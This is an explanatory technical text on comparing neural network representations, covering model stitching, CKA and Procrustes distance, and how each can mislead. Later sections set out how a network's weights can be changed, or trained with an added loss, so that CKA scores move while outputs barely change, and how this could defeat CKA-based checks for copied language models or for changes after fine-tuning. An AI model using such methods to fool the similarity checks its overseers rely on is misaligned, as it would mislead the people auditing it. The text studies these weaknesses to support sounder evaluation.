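A penalty of zero or less means the receiver works at least as well with the sender's layers as with its own. (The paper's definition has "non-negative" here, which should be "non-positive".) Others report relative accuracy, which is the stitched network's accuracy divided by the receiver's. If the receiver is right 94 percent of the time and the stitched network 90 percent, the penalty is 4 percentage points and the relative accuracy is about 96 percent.

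An affine map is a compromise between using no map and using one that is too flexible. Without a map, the test would fail even for two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons. The test would always succeed if the map were too flexible. When Bansal and colleagues also retrained all the receiver's late layers, the test could no longer distinguish a trained sender from an untrained one.

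### Similarities that CKA misses

In 2021, Bansal and colleagues used stitching to test whether successful networks develop compatible representations even when their training differs. Their main comparisons on CIFAR-10 gave these results:

| Difference between the networks | Stitching | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | penalty of at most 3 points | varies, can be near 0 |
| Training with or without labels | penalty of at most 3 points | 0.35 to 0.9 |
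| 25,000 or 5,000 training images | sender with more images lowers the error | as low as 0 |
| Double or quarter width | wider sender lowers the error | 0.7 to 0.9 |

The first row covers convolutional networks of several sizes and a vision transformer. On ImageNet, stitching networks trained without labels into a conventionally trained one gave a penalty of at most 5 points. Early layers worked in a classifier for the original ten classes even when they came from a network trained only to distinguish animals from objects, or from one trained with half its labels randomized.

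Bansal and colleagues give an example of how CKA and stitching can disagree. Adding 1,000 neurons with random activations to a layer lowers CKA, but the stitching map can give the new neurons zero weight, so the penalty stays the same. The dominant images that Nguyen and colleagues found probably explain some of the low CKA scores between training runs, because the receiving network may not need those images to lie far from the rest. A change can also affect stitching but not CKA. Shuffling the positions in a convolutional layer's activation maps leaves CKA unchanged if each image is one row, but a 1×1 convolution cannot undo the shuffle.

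Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, independently tested stitching on three kinds of convolutional network, each time joining networks that differed only in their starting weights. With stitching maps trained on the task, a ResNet-20 kept nearly all of its accuracy at most layers and 80 percent of it at the worst layer. Stitching worked better in wider networks.

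They also measured CKA between the converted activations and the receiver's own while training the map. The map started from the least-squares fit to the receiver's activations, and CKA fell as the stitched network improved. In another experiment, they stitched a network to itself, starting from the identity map, and added a penalty on CKA. CKA dropped below 0.7 while accuracy hardly changed. For comparison, converted activations in their ResNets had an average CKA of 0.92 with the receiver's. These results support the case against relying on CKA, but also show that stitching can succeed without reproducing the receiver's representation.

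### Stitching the three small networks

In the running example, A stitches perfectly into C, although their CKA is 0.02. Rescaling A's two neurons is enough for C's output step to be right on all four inputs. That step uses only the sign of the second neuron, so A's original activations would have worked too.

A does not stitch perfectly into B, although their CKA is 0.9999. B's output depends on u3, which is uncorrelated with every linear combination of A's neurons, with or without an added constant. An affine map fitted to B's activations by least squares therefore sets B's second neuron to zero on every input, which leaves B's output step without the information it needs.

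Training the map on B's answers instead gives a higher score. Those answers are +, −, − and +. In A, inputs 1 and 4 lie at opposite corners of a rectangle, as do inputs 2 and 3, so no straight line separates the two pairs. A line can still put three of the four inputs on the correct side. For example, the map can feed B's second neuron

0.2 × (A's first neuron) + 2 × (A's second neuron) − 1,

which gives 1, −1, −1 and −3, so only input 4 gets the wrong answer. The stitched accuracy is 75 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, even though the map has recovered nothing of u3.

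*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA, can be used to bound the error after stitching. Any such bound must allow for pairs like A and B, whose outputs depend on a direction with about 1 percent of the variance. Alignment can also be low without a large stitching error, as it is for A and C.

### Distant layers that stitch well

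In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 ResNet designs with 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10 and stitched every layer of each network into every layer of the others. They expected each layer to fit only its counterpart and perhaps a few neighbors. Instead, stitching worked well whenever the layer sending its output was at the same relative depth as the layer receiving it, or deeper, even if the two were far apart. Many of these combinations reached about 90 percent accuracy, close to that of the original networks.

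Hernandez and colleagues offered two explanations. Late layers might retain much more detail about the image than people assume. Or the map might produce activations that are unlike any the receiver normally gets but still lead it to the right class. To test the second explanation, they trained other maps to reproduce the receiver's activations. The maps trained on labels usually ended up further from those activations than these other maps did, but not by enough to settle the question.

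Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found stronger evidence for the second explanation. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and checked which layer each method rated as most similar to a given layer. The correct answer is the layer itself within one network, and the layer at the same position between two networks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

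| Method | Within one network: ResNet | Within one network: transformer | Between networks: ResNet | Between networks: transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching, map trained on labels | 63.8 | 24.2 | 35.3 | 10.0 |
| Stitching, map fitted to activations | 100 | 100 | 66.4 | 11.9 |
| Error of the fit to activations | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 25.2 |
| Linear CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.1 | 34.8 |
| Procrustes distance | 100 | 100 | 19.2 | 18.3 |
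| Guessing | 12.5 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 8.3 |

When the stitching maps were trained on labels, a layer often appeared more similar to another layer than to itself. This is partly because many layers score close to the maximum, so small differences decide the ranking. The high scores between distant layers are a more serious finding than the ranking errors.

Balogh and Jelasity trained a separate detector for each layer to distinguish its normal activations from unusual ones. In most cases, the detector could separate the stitched activations from genuine ones almost perfectly. Some stitching maps produced unusual activations even when they connected a layer to itself. Training had started from a near-perfect match and moved away from it to lower the task error.

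### A digit classifier that sorts colors

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained networks to rely on different information. They placed handwritten digits on colored backgrounds, with one color for each digit, so that either the shape or the color was enough to identify the label. The receiver, a digit classifier, had learned from images with random background colors, so it could use only shape. One sender had learned to classify the color and ignore the digit, and another had seen only plain colored squares. At every layer tested, stitching either sender into the receiver gave higher accuracy than the receiver had alone.

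A possible explanation is that the senders passed on information about shape that they did not use themselves. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues used a digit classifier trained on gray images, with an accuracy of 99.0 percent, and trained the map using only plain colored squares, each color standing for one class. The stitched network reached 100 percent accuracy at every layer, even though the inputs contained no information about digits.

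They then replaced the sender's activations with random numbers, drawing one random vector for each class and making 6,000 noisy copies of it. These could also be stitched into the digit classifier. They repeated the test with 1,000 such clusters and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Accuracy stayed below 5 percent when the noise was stitched in before either of the first two blocks, but it was 96.6 percent at the third block and 100 percent from the fourth on. The receiver's own accuracy on photographs was 76.1 percent.

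An ImageNet network could even be stitched to a network that classifies birdsong recordings. The birdsong network identified ten species with 78.0 percent accuracy. When a map connected the ImageNet network to the birdsong network's final layer, the stitched network classified photographs from ten ImageNet classes with 88.4 percent accuracy. Connecting them one block earlier gave 75.6 percent, slightly below the birdsong network's accuracy on birdsong.

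Some combinations did not work. A ResNet-50 trained on images with altered textures, which force a network to rely on shape, reached at most 49.2 percent when stitched into the standard ImageNet network. Smith and colleagues attribute this to the sender's weaker performance on its own task, which suggests that its classes were less clearly separated.

### How an affine map can learn the labels

These results have a simple geometric explanation. Suppose the sender's activations form one tight cluster per class, with centers m₁ to mₖ. For each class, choose an activation tᵢ that the receiver's late layers assign to that class. An affine map Wx + b sends every center to its target if

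W(mᵢ − m₁) = tᵢ − t₁ for i = 2, …, k, and b = t₁ − Wm₁.

Such a W exists whenever the k − 1 differences between the centers are linearly independent. Random centers meet this condition if the layer has at least k − 1 neurons. The final hidden layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons, more than enough for 1,000 clusters. If the clusters are tight, the other activations land close to their targets and get the same labels. This holds regardless of what the clusters represent.

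In earlier convolutional layers, the map must use the same weights at every image position, so it cannot send a whole pattern of activations to an arbitrary target. This is probably part of why the noise failed before the first two blocks of the ResNet-50, although Smith and colleagues think longer training might have helped.

They tested the role of clusters by adding noise around the centers. In a digit classifier, stitched accuracy fell from 99.7 to 96.0 percent as the noise doubled. They also stitched a digit classifier to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8. In the later layers, the map learned the new labels almost perfectly, which required mapping each digit to the same network's representation of a different digit.

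The same thing can happen in the running example. If we stitch A into B but train the map on A's answers instead of B's, the map only has to copy A's second neuron into B's second neuron for the stitched network to give A's answer on all four inputs. B alone gives A's answer on only two. The converted activations are not unusual for B, because A and B place their inputs at the same four points and differ only in which input is at which point. A detector that looks at activations one at a time, without knowing which input each belongs to, could not find anything wrong.

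### Whether this is still the original test

One objection is that these demonstrations use a different test from that of Bansal and colleagues, who trained the map on the task both networks had learned and checked whether the receiver could still perform it. A digit classifier that sorts colored squares is performing a new task, so its success does not show that ordinary stitching is misleading.

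Smith and colleagues acknowledge the departure and say it was necessary to rule out leaked information about shape. They also point to their first experiment, which kept the original setting. In that experiment, the sender and receiver could both classify the images with matching colors and digits, and the map was trained on those same images. Stitching still did not reveal that one network used color and the other shape.

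This answer refutes the claim that stitchable networks capture the same information, but not the narrower claim that the sender's activations are sufficient for the task on the images tested. Color is sufficient when the images' colors and digits always match. The experiments with colored squares and noise show what a map can learn, but not how much such learning contributes to an ordinary stitching score. Balogh and Jelasity provide more direct evidence on that question, since they used the original task and still found unusual activations and high scores between distant layers.

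Smith and colleagues also made their test harder in one respect by usually comparing the stitched network's accuracy with the receiver's accuracy on its own task. When the data suit only the sender, the receiver's accuracy on them is a very low standard. For example, the standard ImageNet network placed the correct class among its top five for only about 16 percent of the images with altered textures.

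### Matching activations instead of labels

The most direct remedy is to train the map without labels. Direct matching uses ordinary least squares to find the affine map that brings the sender's activations as close as possible to the receiver's for the same inputs. One can then measure either the remaining error or the stitched network's accuracy. Balogh and Jelasity favor accuracy because it combines a geometric match with a test of function.

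In their experiments, direct matching produced normal-looking activations whenever its stitched accuracy was high, and it always identified a layer as most similar to itself. They also ran tests modeled on those of Ding and colleagues, correlating each similarity score with differences in the accuracy of linear classifiers trained on the layers. Across twelve combinations of test, dataset and architecture, the Spearman correlation for direct matching never fell below 0.86. The lowest value was 0.63 for CKA and 0.42 for PWCCA, and one correlation for Procrustes distance was not significant. As in the earlier benchmark, much of this success may come from distinguishing early from late layers.

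Direct matching can also make compatible representations look incompatible. A least-squares fit penalizes errors of the same size equally, whether or not they change the receiving network's output. In 2021, Csiszárik and colleagues found that direct matching did well at many layers, but at some layers it lost most of the accuracy while a map trained on the task succeeded. The difference was larger when they limited the map to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions.

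The running example shows why. Suppose one stitches A to itself with a map that can transmit only one dimension. A map fitted by direct matching keeps u1, which has 99 percent of the variance, but loses u2, which determines A's output. A map trained on A's answers keeps u2 and gets every answer right.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, compare direct matching with an intermediate solution, functional latent alignment. This method runs the converted activations through the receiver and compares the result with the receiver's normal activations at every layer from the stitch to the last one before the output. The map minimizes the average of these differences, each divided by the size of that layer's normal activations. Errors that later layers remove therefore count less than errors that persist.

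| Training objective | What the map minimizes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | error on the task | can learn the task from any separable activations |
| Receiver's outputs | difference from the receiver's class probabilities | can match outputs through unusual activations |
| Later layers | average difference from the stitch to the last hidden layer | can still use cues neither network learned |
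| Direct matching | difference at the stitched layer | ignores which errors affect the output |

Csiszárik and colleagues found that training on labels and on the receiver's outputs gave highly correlated results. Athanasiadis and colleagues found that the two can behave differently, so studies should report which one they used.

None of the four objectives fully prevents the map from using cues that neither network learned. Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched a network trained on ten ImageNet classes into one trained on CIFAR-10. They marked the images used for the stitch with colored pixels that revealed the class. Neither network had seen such pixels before, but all four objectives, including direct matching, produced maps that relied on them. Direct matching never uses the labels, but the receiver's activations depend on the class, so a cue to the class helps predict them.

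### Using inputs that look the same to the sender

Athanasiadis and colleagues argue that changing the objective is not enough, because ordinary stitching does not test what each network ignores. Their invariance-aware stitching changes the training inputs:

1. For each training image, start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the sender's activations are almost the same as for the original image.
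2. Train the map on these artificial images, with the unmodified receiver's outputs or activations for the same artificial images as targets.
3. Test the stitched network on ordinary images and measure how closely its class probabilities agree with the receiver's.

Suppose a sender detects only color, and the original image shows a 1 on a green background. The artificial image only has to be green. A receiver that classifies shapes will respond to it differently than to a 1, so the map learns from the wrong targets and fails on ordinary images. If both networks ignore the same features, the receiver responds to the artificial image as it would to the original, and the map learns the same thing it would have learned from the original.

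Training the map on correct labels would not work, because the sender's activations and the labels are almost the same for the original and artificial images, so the map would learn the same thing from both. The other three objectives work because their targets come from the receiver.

In the main test, the receiver was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The senders were the receiver itself, a copy trained from different starting weights, a network trained mostly without labels, and one trained on images with a colored pixel that revealed the class. The last sender did little better than chance on normal CIFAR-10 images, but ordinary stitching gave it a high score in the deep layers with every objective. With the artificial images, its agreement with the receiver quickly fell to chance. The other senders' scores also fell, and fell further the more a sender's training differed from the receiver's.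 In the experiment with colored pixels that neither network had seen, the maps nearly stopped relying on those pixels.

Ordinary stitching had suggested that networks adversarially trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to an image were functionally similar to non-resistant networks on normal images. Invariance-aware stitching showed differences between them. It also showed that pairs of resistant networks agreed more than other pairs did.

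Two ordinary networks can score low on this method because they respond differently to its artificial images, yet still use the same features in photographs. The artificial images start as noise and may not resemble anything the networks will ever process. The low agreement between non-resistant networks with different starting weights may partly reflect their responses to these unusual images. Athanasiadis and colleagues note that there is no independent standard of functional similarity to check the scores against.

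No single objective worked best with the artificial images in these tests. Matching the receiver's outputs generally gave the highest agreement in transformers but allowed more reliance on unseen cues. Direct matching prevented that reliance most effectively in a small vision transformer but gave lower agreement. All the tests used image classifiers. Applying the method to language models would require a different way of constructing inputs, because text consists of separate tokens that can't be adjusted gradually like pixels.

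### Direction and capacity

Stitching from one network into another can succeed while the reverse fails. Almudévar and Ortega explain this for two layers of the same network. The intervening layers form a map from the earlier activations to the later ones, so a sufficiently flexible stitching map always works in that direction. In the reverse direction, stitching fails if the later layer has lost information the task requires.

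With the simple maps used in practice, the asymmetry is often reversed. Hernandez and colleagues found that late layers could be stitched into early ones, but not the reverse. A 1×1 convolution cannot compute what the skipped layers compute, whereas late activations already separate the classes. The direction in which stitching succeeds therefore depends on the map as well as on the information in the two layers.

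Almudévar and Ortega recommend training a map in each direction and reporting the lower relative accuracy. In their large comparison of vision networks, the difference between the two directions was often near zero but sometimes large.

Bansal and colleagues saw the asymmetry as an advantage because it could show which of two representations is better. Smith and colleagues found that this interpretation leads to a contradiction, with each representation better than the other. On images where color and digit match, using the network trained on plain colors as the sender raised the digit classifier's accuracy from 97.8 to 99.9 percent, while using the digit classifier as the sender raised the color network's accuracy from 68.6 to 98.5 percent. Stitching the digit classifier to itself also raised its accuracy to 99.5 percent, so part of the improvement must come from the stitching map.

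A more flexible map can only improve the best achievable fit. In the running example, stitching A into B gives 75 percent accuracy with an affine map, but 100 percent with a map that can multiply A's two neurons together to recover u3. A stitching score is therefore incomplete without a description of the map.

Bansal and colleagues found that enlarging the convolution from 1×1 to 9×9 had little effect for ResNet-18 networks with different starting weights. The 1×1 convolution already worked almost perfectly, so this result does not show that capacity is unimportant. Reducing capacity does not solve the problem either. Smith and colleagues penalized large weights in the map, and a mild penalty still let a color network stitch into a digit network with at least 99.9 percent accuracy. Stronger penalties reduced that accuracy at most layers but also stopped the color network from stitching reliably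 into itself.

Even an affine map between two language-model layers of 4,096 neurons has about 16.8 million weights. It can fit any target activations exactly on 4,097 or fewer inputs in general position, even if the networks are unrelated. The map must therefore be evaluated on inputs not used to train it, and the training set should contain many more inputs than the layer has neurons.

### Controls for a stitching experiment

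The most important control is an untrained sender with the same architecture, stitched at the same layer with the same data and training budget. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* proposes using a randomly initialized network this way to measure how much the map learns by itself. Bansal and colleagues found that the penalty for an untrained sender was high in late layers but low in early ones. A low penalty in an early layer is therefore weak evidence that two networks have learned similar features.

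This control would have shown that the result with colored squares was misleading. Smith and colleagues found that an untrained sender also reached 100 percent accuracy at every layer when stitched into the gray-image digit classifier. A linear classifier could read the colors from the untrained network's activations without error, so the stitch did not need anything the sender learned in training.

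Comparing against an untrained sender is not a sufficient control when the trained sender separates the classes better but uses different cues from the receiver. Another control is to train the map on deliberately shifted labels, as in the experiment that turned a 7 into an 8. This tests whether the map can assign arbitrary labels at the chosen layer. If accuracy is as high with shifted labels as with correct ones, it is not evidence that the two representations correspond. A third control is to train a linear classifier directly on the sender's activations. If it matches the stitched network's accuracy, the receiver's late layers may be contributing little.

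Stitching the receiver to itself shows how much the map improves accuracy when the two networks are identical. Comparing predictions on each input is more informative than comparing accuracies. Where the suspected cues can be separated, tests of the stitched network should also include inputs on which they conflict, such as a 7 with the background color of a 3 in the colored digits example. If the network classifies this image as a 3, it is using the sender's color information, regardless of its accuracy on images whose digit and color match.

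A failed stitch also needs checking, because the map may have trained badly. Csiszárik and colleagues trained maps from 50 random starting points and 50 least-squares fits. Some of the random starts got stuck at low accuracy, while the least-squares starts did consistently well. Balogh and Jelasity still consider maps trained on labels useful for showing that two representations are not functionally similar. If such a map fails from several starting points, including a least-squares fit, then even training on the correct labels was not enough to make the sender's activations work in the receiver.

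## Changing a score on purpose without changing behavior

Anyone who controls a network's weights can change its similarity scores while leaving its outputs almost the same. The outputs depend only on the activation directions that later weights use. CKA and Procrustes distance cover every direction and don't take the later weights into account, so they can't distinguish the directions the network uses from those it ignores.

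### Directions the next layer ignores

If x is a layer's response to one input, the next layer computes xW + b, where W holds its weights and b its constants. Suppose a direction v is perpendicular to the incoming weights of every neuron in the next layer, so that vW = 0. Then, for any number s,

(x + s·v)W + b = xW + b.

The shift s can differ between inputs, and no later layer changes. Davari and colleagues noted that such a shift can still lower CKA as much as their theorem about moved inputs allows.

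A layer that feeds into a narrower one always has directions that don't affect the output. In the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Kornblith and colleagues, a layer of 64 neurons leads to 10 class scores, which depend on at most 10 directions, so at least 54 directions have no effect on the output.

In the running example, A's output depends only on its second neuron, so v is the direction of the first. Shifting two of the four inputs by 10 along v is enough to choose the score:

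| A's first neuron on inputs 1 to 4 | A's output | CKA with the original A | CKA with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, −5, −5 (original) | +, −, +, − | 1 | 0.02 |
| 5, −5, −5, 5 | +, −, +, − | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 5, −5, 5, −5 | +, −, +, − | 0.01 | 0.99995 |

Procrustes distance changes along with CKA. The normalized distance between A and C falls from 1.27 to 0.10 when A's first neuron responds as in the last row.

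It is harder to shift the states that a transformer passes from block to block while keeping its behavior exactly the same. All later blocks read the same state, so v would have to be perpendicular to the weights of all of them. Because of normalization, a large shift would also shrink everything else in the state.

A second way to change the score is to rescale individual ReLU neurons and undo the rescaling in their outgoing weights. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, did this to three ImageNet classifiers, drawing each neuron's factor at random between 0 and 2, and compared the last hidden layer before and after on 25,000 images. Averaged over 50 draws, debiased CKA was 0.91 for ResNet-152, 0.90 for DenseNet-121 and 0.94 for GoogLeNet, although the outputs were the same. Procrustes distance reached 23 to 30 percent of its maximum. Mean CCA would not have changed.

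Random factors lower CKA only moderately. The rescaled copies still scored far above pairs of different architectures, which had a debiased CKA between 0.36 and 0.54. Deliberately chosen factors can lower the score much further. In the running example, they can turn A into C, which has a CKA of only 0.02 with A.

Both methods work because a later layer compensates for the change or ignores it. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyzes such changes in deep linear networks.

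### Training a network toward a chosen map

Constructing a shift by hand requires knowing which directions to use. In 2022, Davari and colleagues showed that ordinary gradient descent can find suitable changes by itself. They worked with the CKA map of a network, a grid that shows the CKA between every pair of its layers. Researchers use such maps to compare architectures. Starting from a trained network, they continued training with two losses:

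loss = difference from the original network's outputs + λ · Σᵢⱼ ln cosh(Mᵢⱼ − Tᵢⱼ).

M is the network's current map and T is the target map. The function ln cosh grows quadratically for small differences and linearly for large ones. The weight λ started at 500. At every step, the researchers multiplied λ by 0.8 if validation accuracy had dropped by more than a set tolerance, and divided it by 0.8 otherwise. This pushed the map toward the target as hard as the tolerance allowed.

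The main experiment used a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The original training took 200 passes through the training images, and the manipulation took 30 passes. Accuracy in the table is the percentage of test images classified correctly. In the RBF columns, the bandwidth is a fraction of the median distance.

| Target | Linear CKA | RBF CKA, 0.8 | RBF CKA, 0.4 | Vision transformer |
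|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9 | 85.9 | 85.9 | 88.7 |
| First and last layer similar | 85.4 | 85.5 | 85.7 | 88.3 |
| All layers similar | 85.5 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 88.5 |
| All layers dissimilar | 85.4 | 84.3 | 81.7 | 85.2 |

Raising the scores reduced accuracy by at most 0.6 points. Lowering them had an equally small effect for linear CKA in the convolutional network, but it reduced accuracy by 3.5 points in the vision transformer and by 4.2 points for RBF CKA at the smaller bandwidth. The claim that one can set CKA freely without affecting performance is therefore better supported for high scores than for low ones. Debiasing does not prevent this manipulation, because the maps already used an unbiased estimator.

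To show how much freedom the method gives, Davari and colleagues also used pictures of a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, and a sword as target maps. The maps after training closely resembled the pictures, and accuracy stayed between 85.3 and 85.7 percent.

Wide networks often have a block of similar layers that thinner ones lack. Davari and colleagues therefore chose a more consequential target, training ResNet-34 networks with 2, 4 and 5 times the usual width to match the map of the ordinary one. The block disappeared, and the maps became nearly identical to the target. Accuracy went from 93.9 to 93.3 percent at 2 times the usual width, from 93.7 to 94.1 percent at 4 times, and from 93.7 to 93.2 percent at 5 times. A wide network therefore doesn't have to have the block, which agrees with the results of Nguyen and colleagues.

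The optimization specified a target but not how to reach it. Davari and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer of the network whose layers had all become similar, and part of a single class had moved far away from all other images. Images that lie far out in every layer push all the scores toward 1, as naturally occurring outliers do.

The experiment has two limitations. First, two networks with accuracies of 85.9 and 85.4 percent could in principle disagree on up to 28.7 percent of the images. The first loss should keep the disagreement far below that, but the accuracies alone do not prove it. Second, the scores compare layers within one network, whereas most people who worry about manipulation are concerned with comparisons between two models.

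### Attempts with language models

The second gap matters because CKA-based tests for copied language models give developers a reason to lower the score. In *REEF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed such a test and concluded that developers could not evade it, but their experiments do not support this conclusion.

They first reordered the neurons and multiplied all activations by 0.8, and CKA stayed at exactly 1 because it is invariant to both changes. Their theorem refers to "columnwise scaling", but the proof covers only scaling the whole matrix by one common factor. Armenta's experiment shows that scaling each neuron by its own factor lowers CKA.

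They then fine-tuned OPT-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, with an added loss meant to make it less similar to the original. The similarity did not fall when they combined this loss with an ordinary task. It fell when they used the loss alone, but the model then produced only meaningless text such as repetitions of "and". The added loss was the CKA between the two models' logits, the scores from which a model computes its next-word probabilities, and nearly any change to those scores changes what the model writes. To hide a model's origin, a developer would instead change the hidden layers and hold the outputs fixed, as Davari and colleagues did, but the experiment did not test that.

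*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that training can lower CKA between two language models. It trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters using their CKA with a second, frozen model as a loss. For one pair, CKA fell by 0.63 on the targeted prompts and changed by only 0.01 on ordinary ones. This loss alone damaged the models' ordinary outputs, but adding losses that penalized changes to outputs and activations on ordinary prompts prevented the damage. The training was meant to change how the models respond to the targeted prompts, so the result does not show that CKA can fall this far on inputs where behavior stays the same.

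### Optimizing activations without a network

In 2024, Cloos and colleagues adjusted a matrix of random numbers, with no network involved, to match a recording from a monkey's brain. CKA approached 1 before a classifier could decode the monkey's task from the matrix as well as from the recording. The score from linear regression without a penalty or cross-validation (testing the fit on data not used for fitting) did the same on one recording from the frontal cortex. Even with both safeguards, the regression score came close to 1 at some penalty strengths while the matrix still contained less task information than the recording.

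The matrix acquired the recording's principal components in an order that depended almost entirely on their variances. Cloos and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the recording with random numbers whose components had the same variances. These components appeared at nearly the same scores, although the random numbers encoded nothing. An intermediate score therefore depends more on which high-variance components two representations share than on the information they encode.

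To find out how much a score on one index restricts the score on another, they chose a pair of target scores and adjusted the matrix to minimize the sum of the two differences from those targets. Repeating this over a grid of targets showed which pairs of scores are possible.

| If this score is high | this score | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Angular Procrustes | CKA | must also be high |
| CKA | Angular Procrustes | can be much lower |
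| Angular Procrustes | Linear regression, no penalty | must also be high |
| Linear regression, no penalty | Angular Procrustes | can be much lower |
| Angular Procrustes | Cross-validated ridge regression | can take any value |
| CKA | RSA without centering | largely unrestricted |
| CKA | RSA with centered squared distances | is the same |

The first five rows come from a single recording, and the reachable range may depend on how its variance is distributed. Gradient descent may also have missed some possible combinations. A matrix whose entries can be changed freely is easier to manipulate than a network, which has to produce its activations from inputs and still perform its task. The experiments therefore show how much activations can differ and still produce a given score, while those of Davari and colleagues show how much of that variation is possible in a working network.

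### Ordinary training and models of unknown origin

Davari and colleagues wrote that they did not intend to cast doubt on linear CKA or on work that uses it, since some of the changes they studied may not occur in many applications. But they urged caution when the procedure that produced a model is unknown or uncontrolled, for example with pretrained models from public sources.

The two statements apply to different situations. A researcher who trains all the networks in a study with the same code doesn't have to worry that someone optimized the CKA map. The risk in that case is outliers that arise in ordinary training, such as the blue and white images in the networks of Nguyen and colleagues, and the researcher can look for those directly. A researcher who downloads a model doesn't know which losses were used to train it. Its developer might want it to look unrelated to the model it came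 from, or nearly unchanged after fine-tuning. The experiments show that manipulation is possible and, for small image classifiers, takes little compute, but they are not evidence that anyone has done it to a published model.

A training loss that includes CKA can also change the scores without anyone intending to deceive. Wertheizer and colleagues used CKA in training for a practical purpose, and others have used it to train compressed models. Once a model has been trained on CKA, its CKA score is a poor measure of whether the training achieved anything else.

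The choice of inputs can also affect a score without changing either model. *SELF* (2025) applied the method of Zhang and colleagues to Llama-2-7B and unrelated models, using 200 inputs from each of several datasets. The scores varied widely with the dataset and reached 0.68 on SST2, a set of film reviews. Some of the similarity may be due to chance, because the method uses CKA without debiasing. Someone who wanted to claim that another developer's model is a copy could report only the dataset with the highest score.

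### Checks for a manipulated score

Recomputing the score on **fresh inputs** is the check with the clearest test results. It exposes a score that depends on selected inputs, as the comparison across datasets shows, but it did not expose the optimized maps. Davari and colleagues trained the maps on one set of CIFAR-10 images and measured them on another, and the manipulation persisted. They also ran the wide ResNets on Patch Camelyon, a dataset of microscope images of lymph node tissue, and the maps still resembled the thin network's. When a manipulation targets one kind of input, as in the language models of Wertheizer and colleagues, new inputs reveal it only if they include both that kind and others.

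Davari and colleagues recommend using several indices, Procrustes distance in particular, but they did not test whether other indices reveal their manipulated networks. The results of Cloos and colleagues help in choosing which to combine, since angular Procrustes similarity provides a further check when CKA is high, but CKA adds none when angular Procrustes similarity is already high. However, their method also adjusts two scores at once, so someone manipulating the scores could include both indices in the loss.

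Several similarity measures can also agree with one another and still miss a deliberate change. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) describes a small digit classifier trained with an extra loss that pushed its neurons to specialize in single digits. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5 percent. As the loss weight rose from 0 to 50, a measure that compares the arrangement of the neurons, rather than that of the inputs, fell from 1.00 to 0.28. RSA, CKA and Procrustes all stayed above 0.93 up to a weight of 10. All three compare the geometry of the inputs, so using them together did not reveal the reorganization.

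**Rescoring without extreme inputs** removed the naturally occurring block in the networks of Nguyen and colleagues. It should also work on the network in which part of one class had moved away, since that part makes up less than a tenth of the images. Davari and colleagues plotted the displaced images but did not recompute the map without them, so this is untested. The check cannot work against every manipulation, because rescaling neurons need not create extreme inputs. In the altered versions of network A, all four inputs are equally far from the center.

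Behavior tests show whether a change in a similarity score reflects a change in what the network does. Davari and colleagues tested the networks with altered linear CKA maps on CIFAR-10-C, which contains images degraded by effects such as noise, blur and fog. The original network's average accuracy was 66.0 percent, and the altered networks' was between 65.5 and 66.0 percent. Such a large change in CKA with so little change in accuracy is a reason to distrust the score as a measure of behavior. It does not prove manipulation, because networks that compute the same function can have a low CKA without anyone interfering.

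When the weights are available, one can also compare what the next layer receives, XW, instead of X. Multiplying by W removes a shift perpendicular to the next layer's weights and a rescaling that those weights undo. The product is u2 for network A and both of its altered versions, so their CKA is 1. With skip connections, W has to include the weights of every later layer that uses the activations. This follows from the algebra, but the experiments above did not test it on an optimized network, where training changed all the layers together and may also have changed the next layer's inputs.

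## Measuring how far fine-tuning has moved a language model

Suppose a developer tests a language model for harmful behavior and then trains it further for a new task. Computing CKA between the two versions takes much less work than repeating all the tests, because it requires only one pass over a few hundred prompts. But the evidence does not support concluding from a score of 0.99 that the model has hardly changed and that the old test results still hold.

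### Comparing neuron by neuron

A fine-tuned model inherits the original's neurons, so one can subtract one activation matrix from the other directly. If X holds the original activations and Y the new ones, the relative distance is

‖X − Y‖ / ‖X‖,

without any centering or rotation. It is zero only if every activation is the same as before. CKA is 1 under much weaker conditions, since it ignores rotations, changes of overall scale and constants added to a neuron. Between separately trained networks, such differences are mostly arbitrary. After fine-tuning they usually matter, because the later layers still read the same neurons, often with nearly the same weights.

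Network A from the running example shows the difference. Its output is still the sign of its second neuron, and only its activations change:

| Change to A | Output on inputs 1 to 4 | CKA with the original | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +, −, +, − | 1 | 0 |
| The two neurons swap responses | +, +, −, − | 1 | 1.41 |
| The second neuron rises by 1 on every input | +, +, +, + | 1 | 0.20 |
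| The first neuron responds with 5, −5, −5, 5 | +, −, +, − | 0.0001 | 1.41 |

The swap and the constant shift each change the output on half of the inputs, but CKA detects neither. The last change, from the previous section, leaves the output the same but lowers CKA to nearly 0. Relative distance detects all three changes but does not show which ones affect the output. The constant shift changes as many outputs as the swap, but its relative distance is only a seventh as large.

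CKA's invariances are still useful when the neurons no longer correspond. Zhang and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with pruned versions that have 1.3 billion parameters and 2,048 neurons per layer instead of 4,096. The weights could not be matched, but CKA was between 0.94 and 0.97. Someone who downloads a model of unknown origin may need these invariances, but a developer comparing two checkpoints from the same training run does not.

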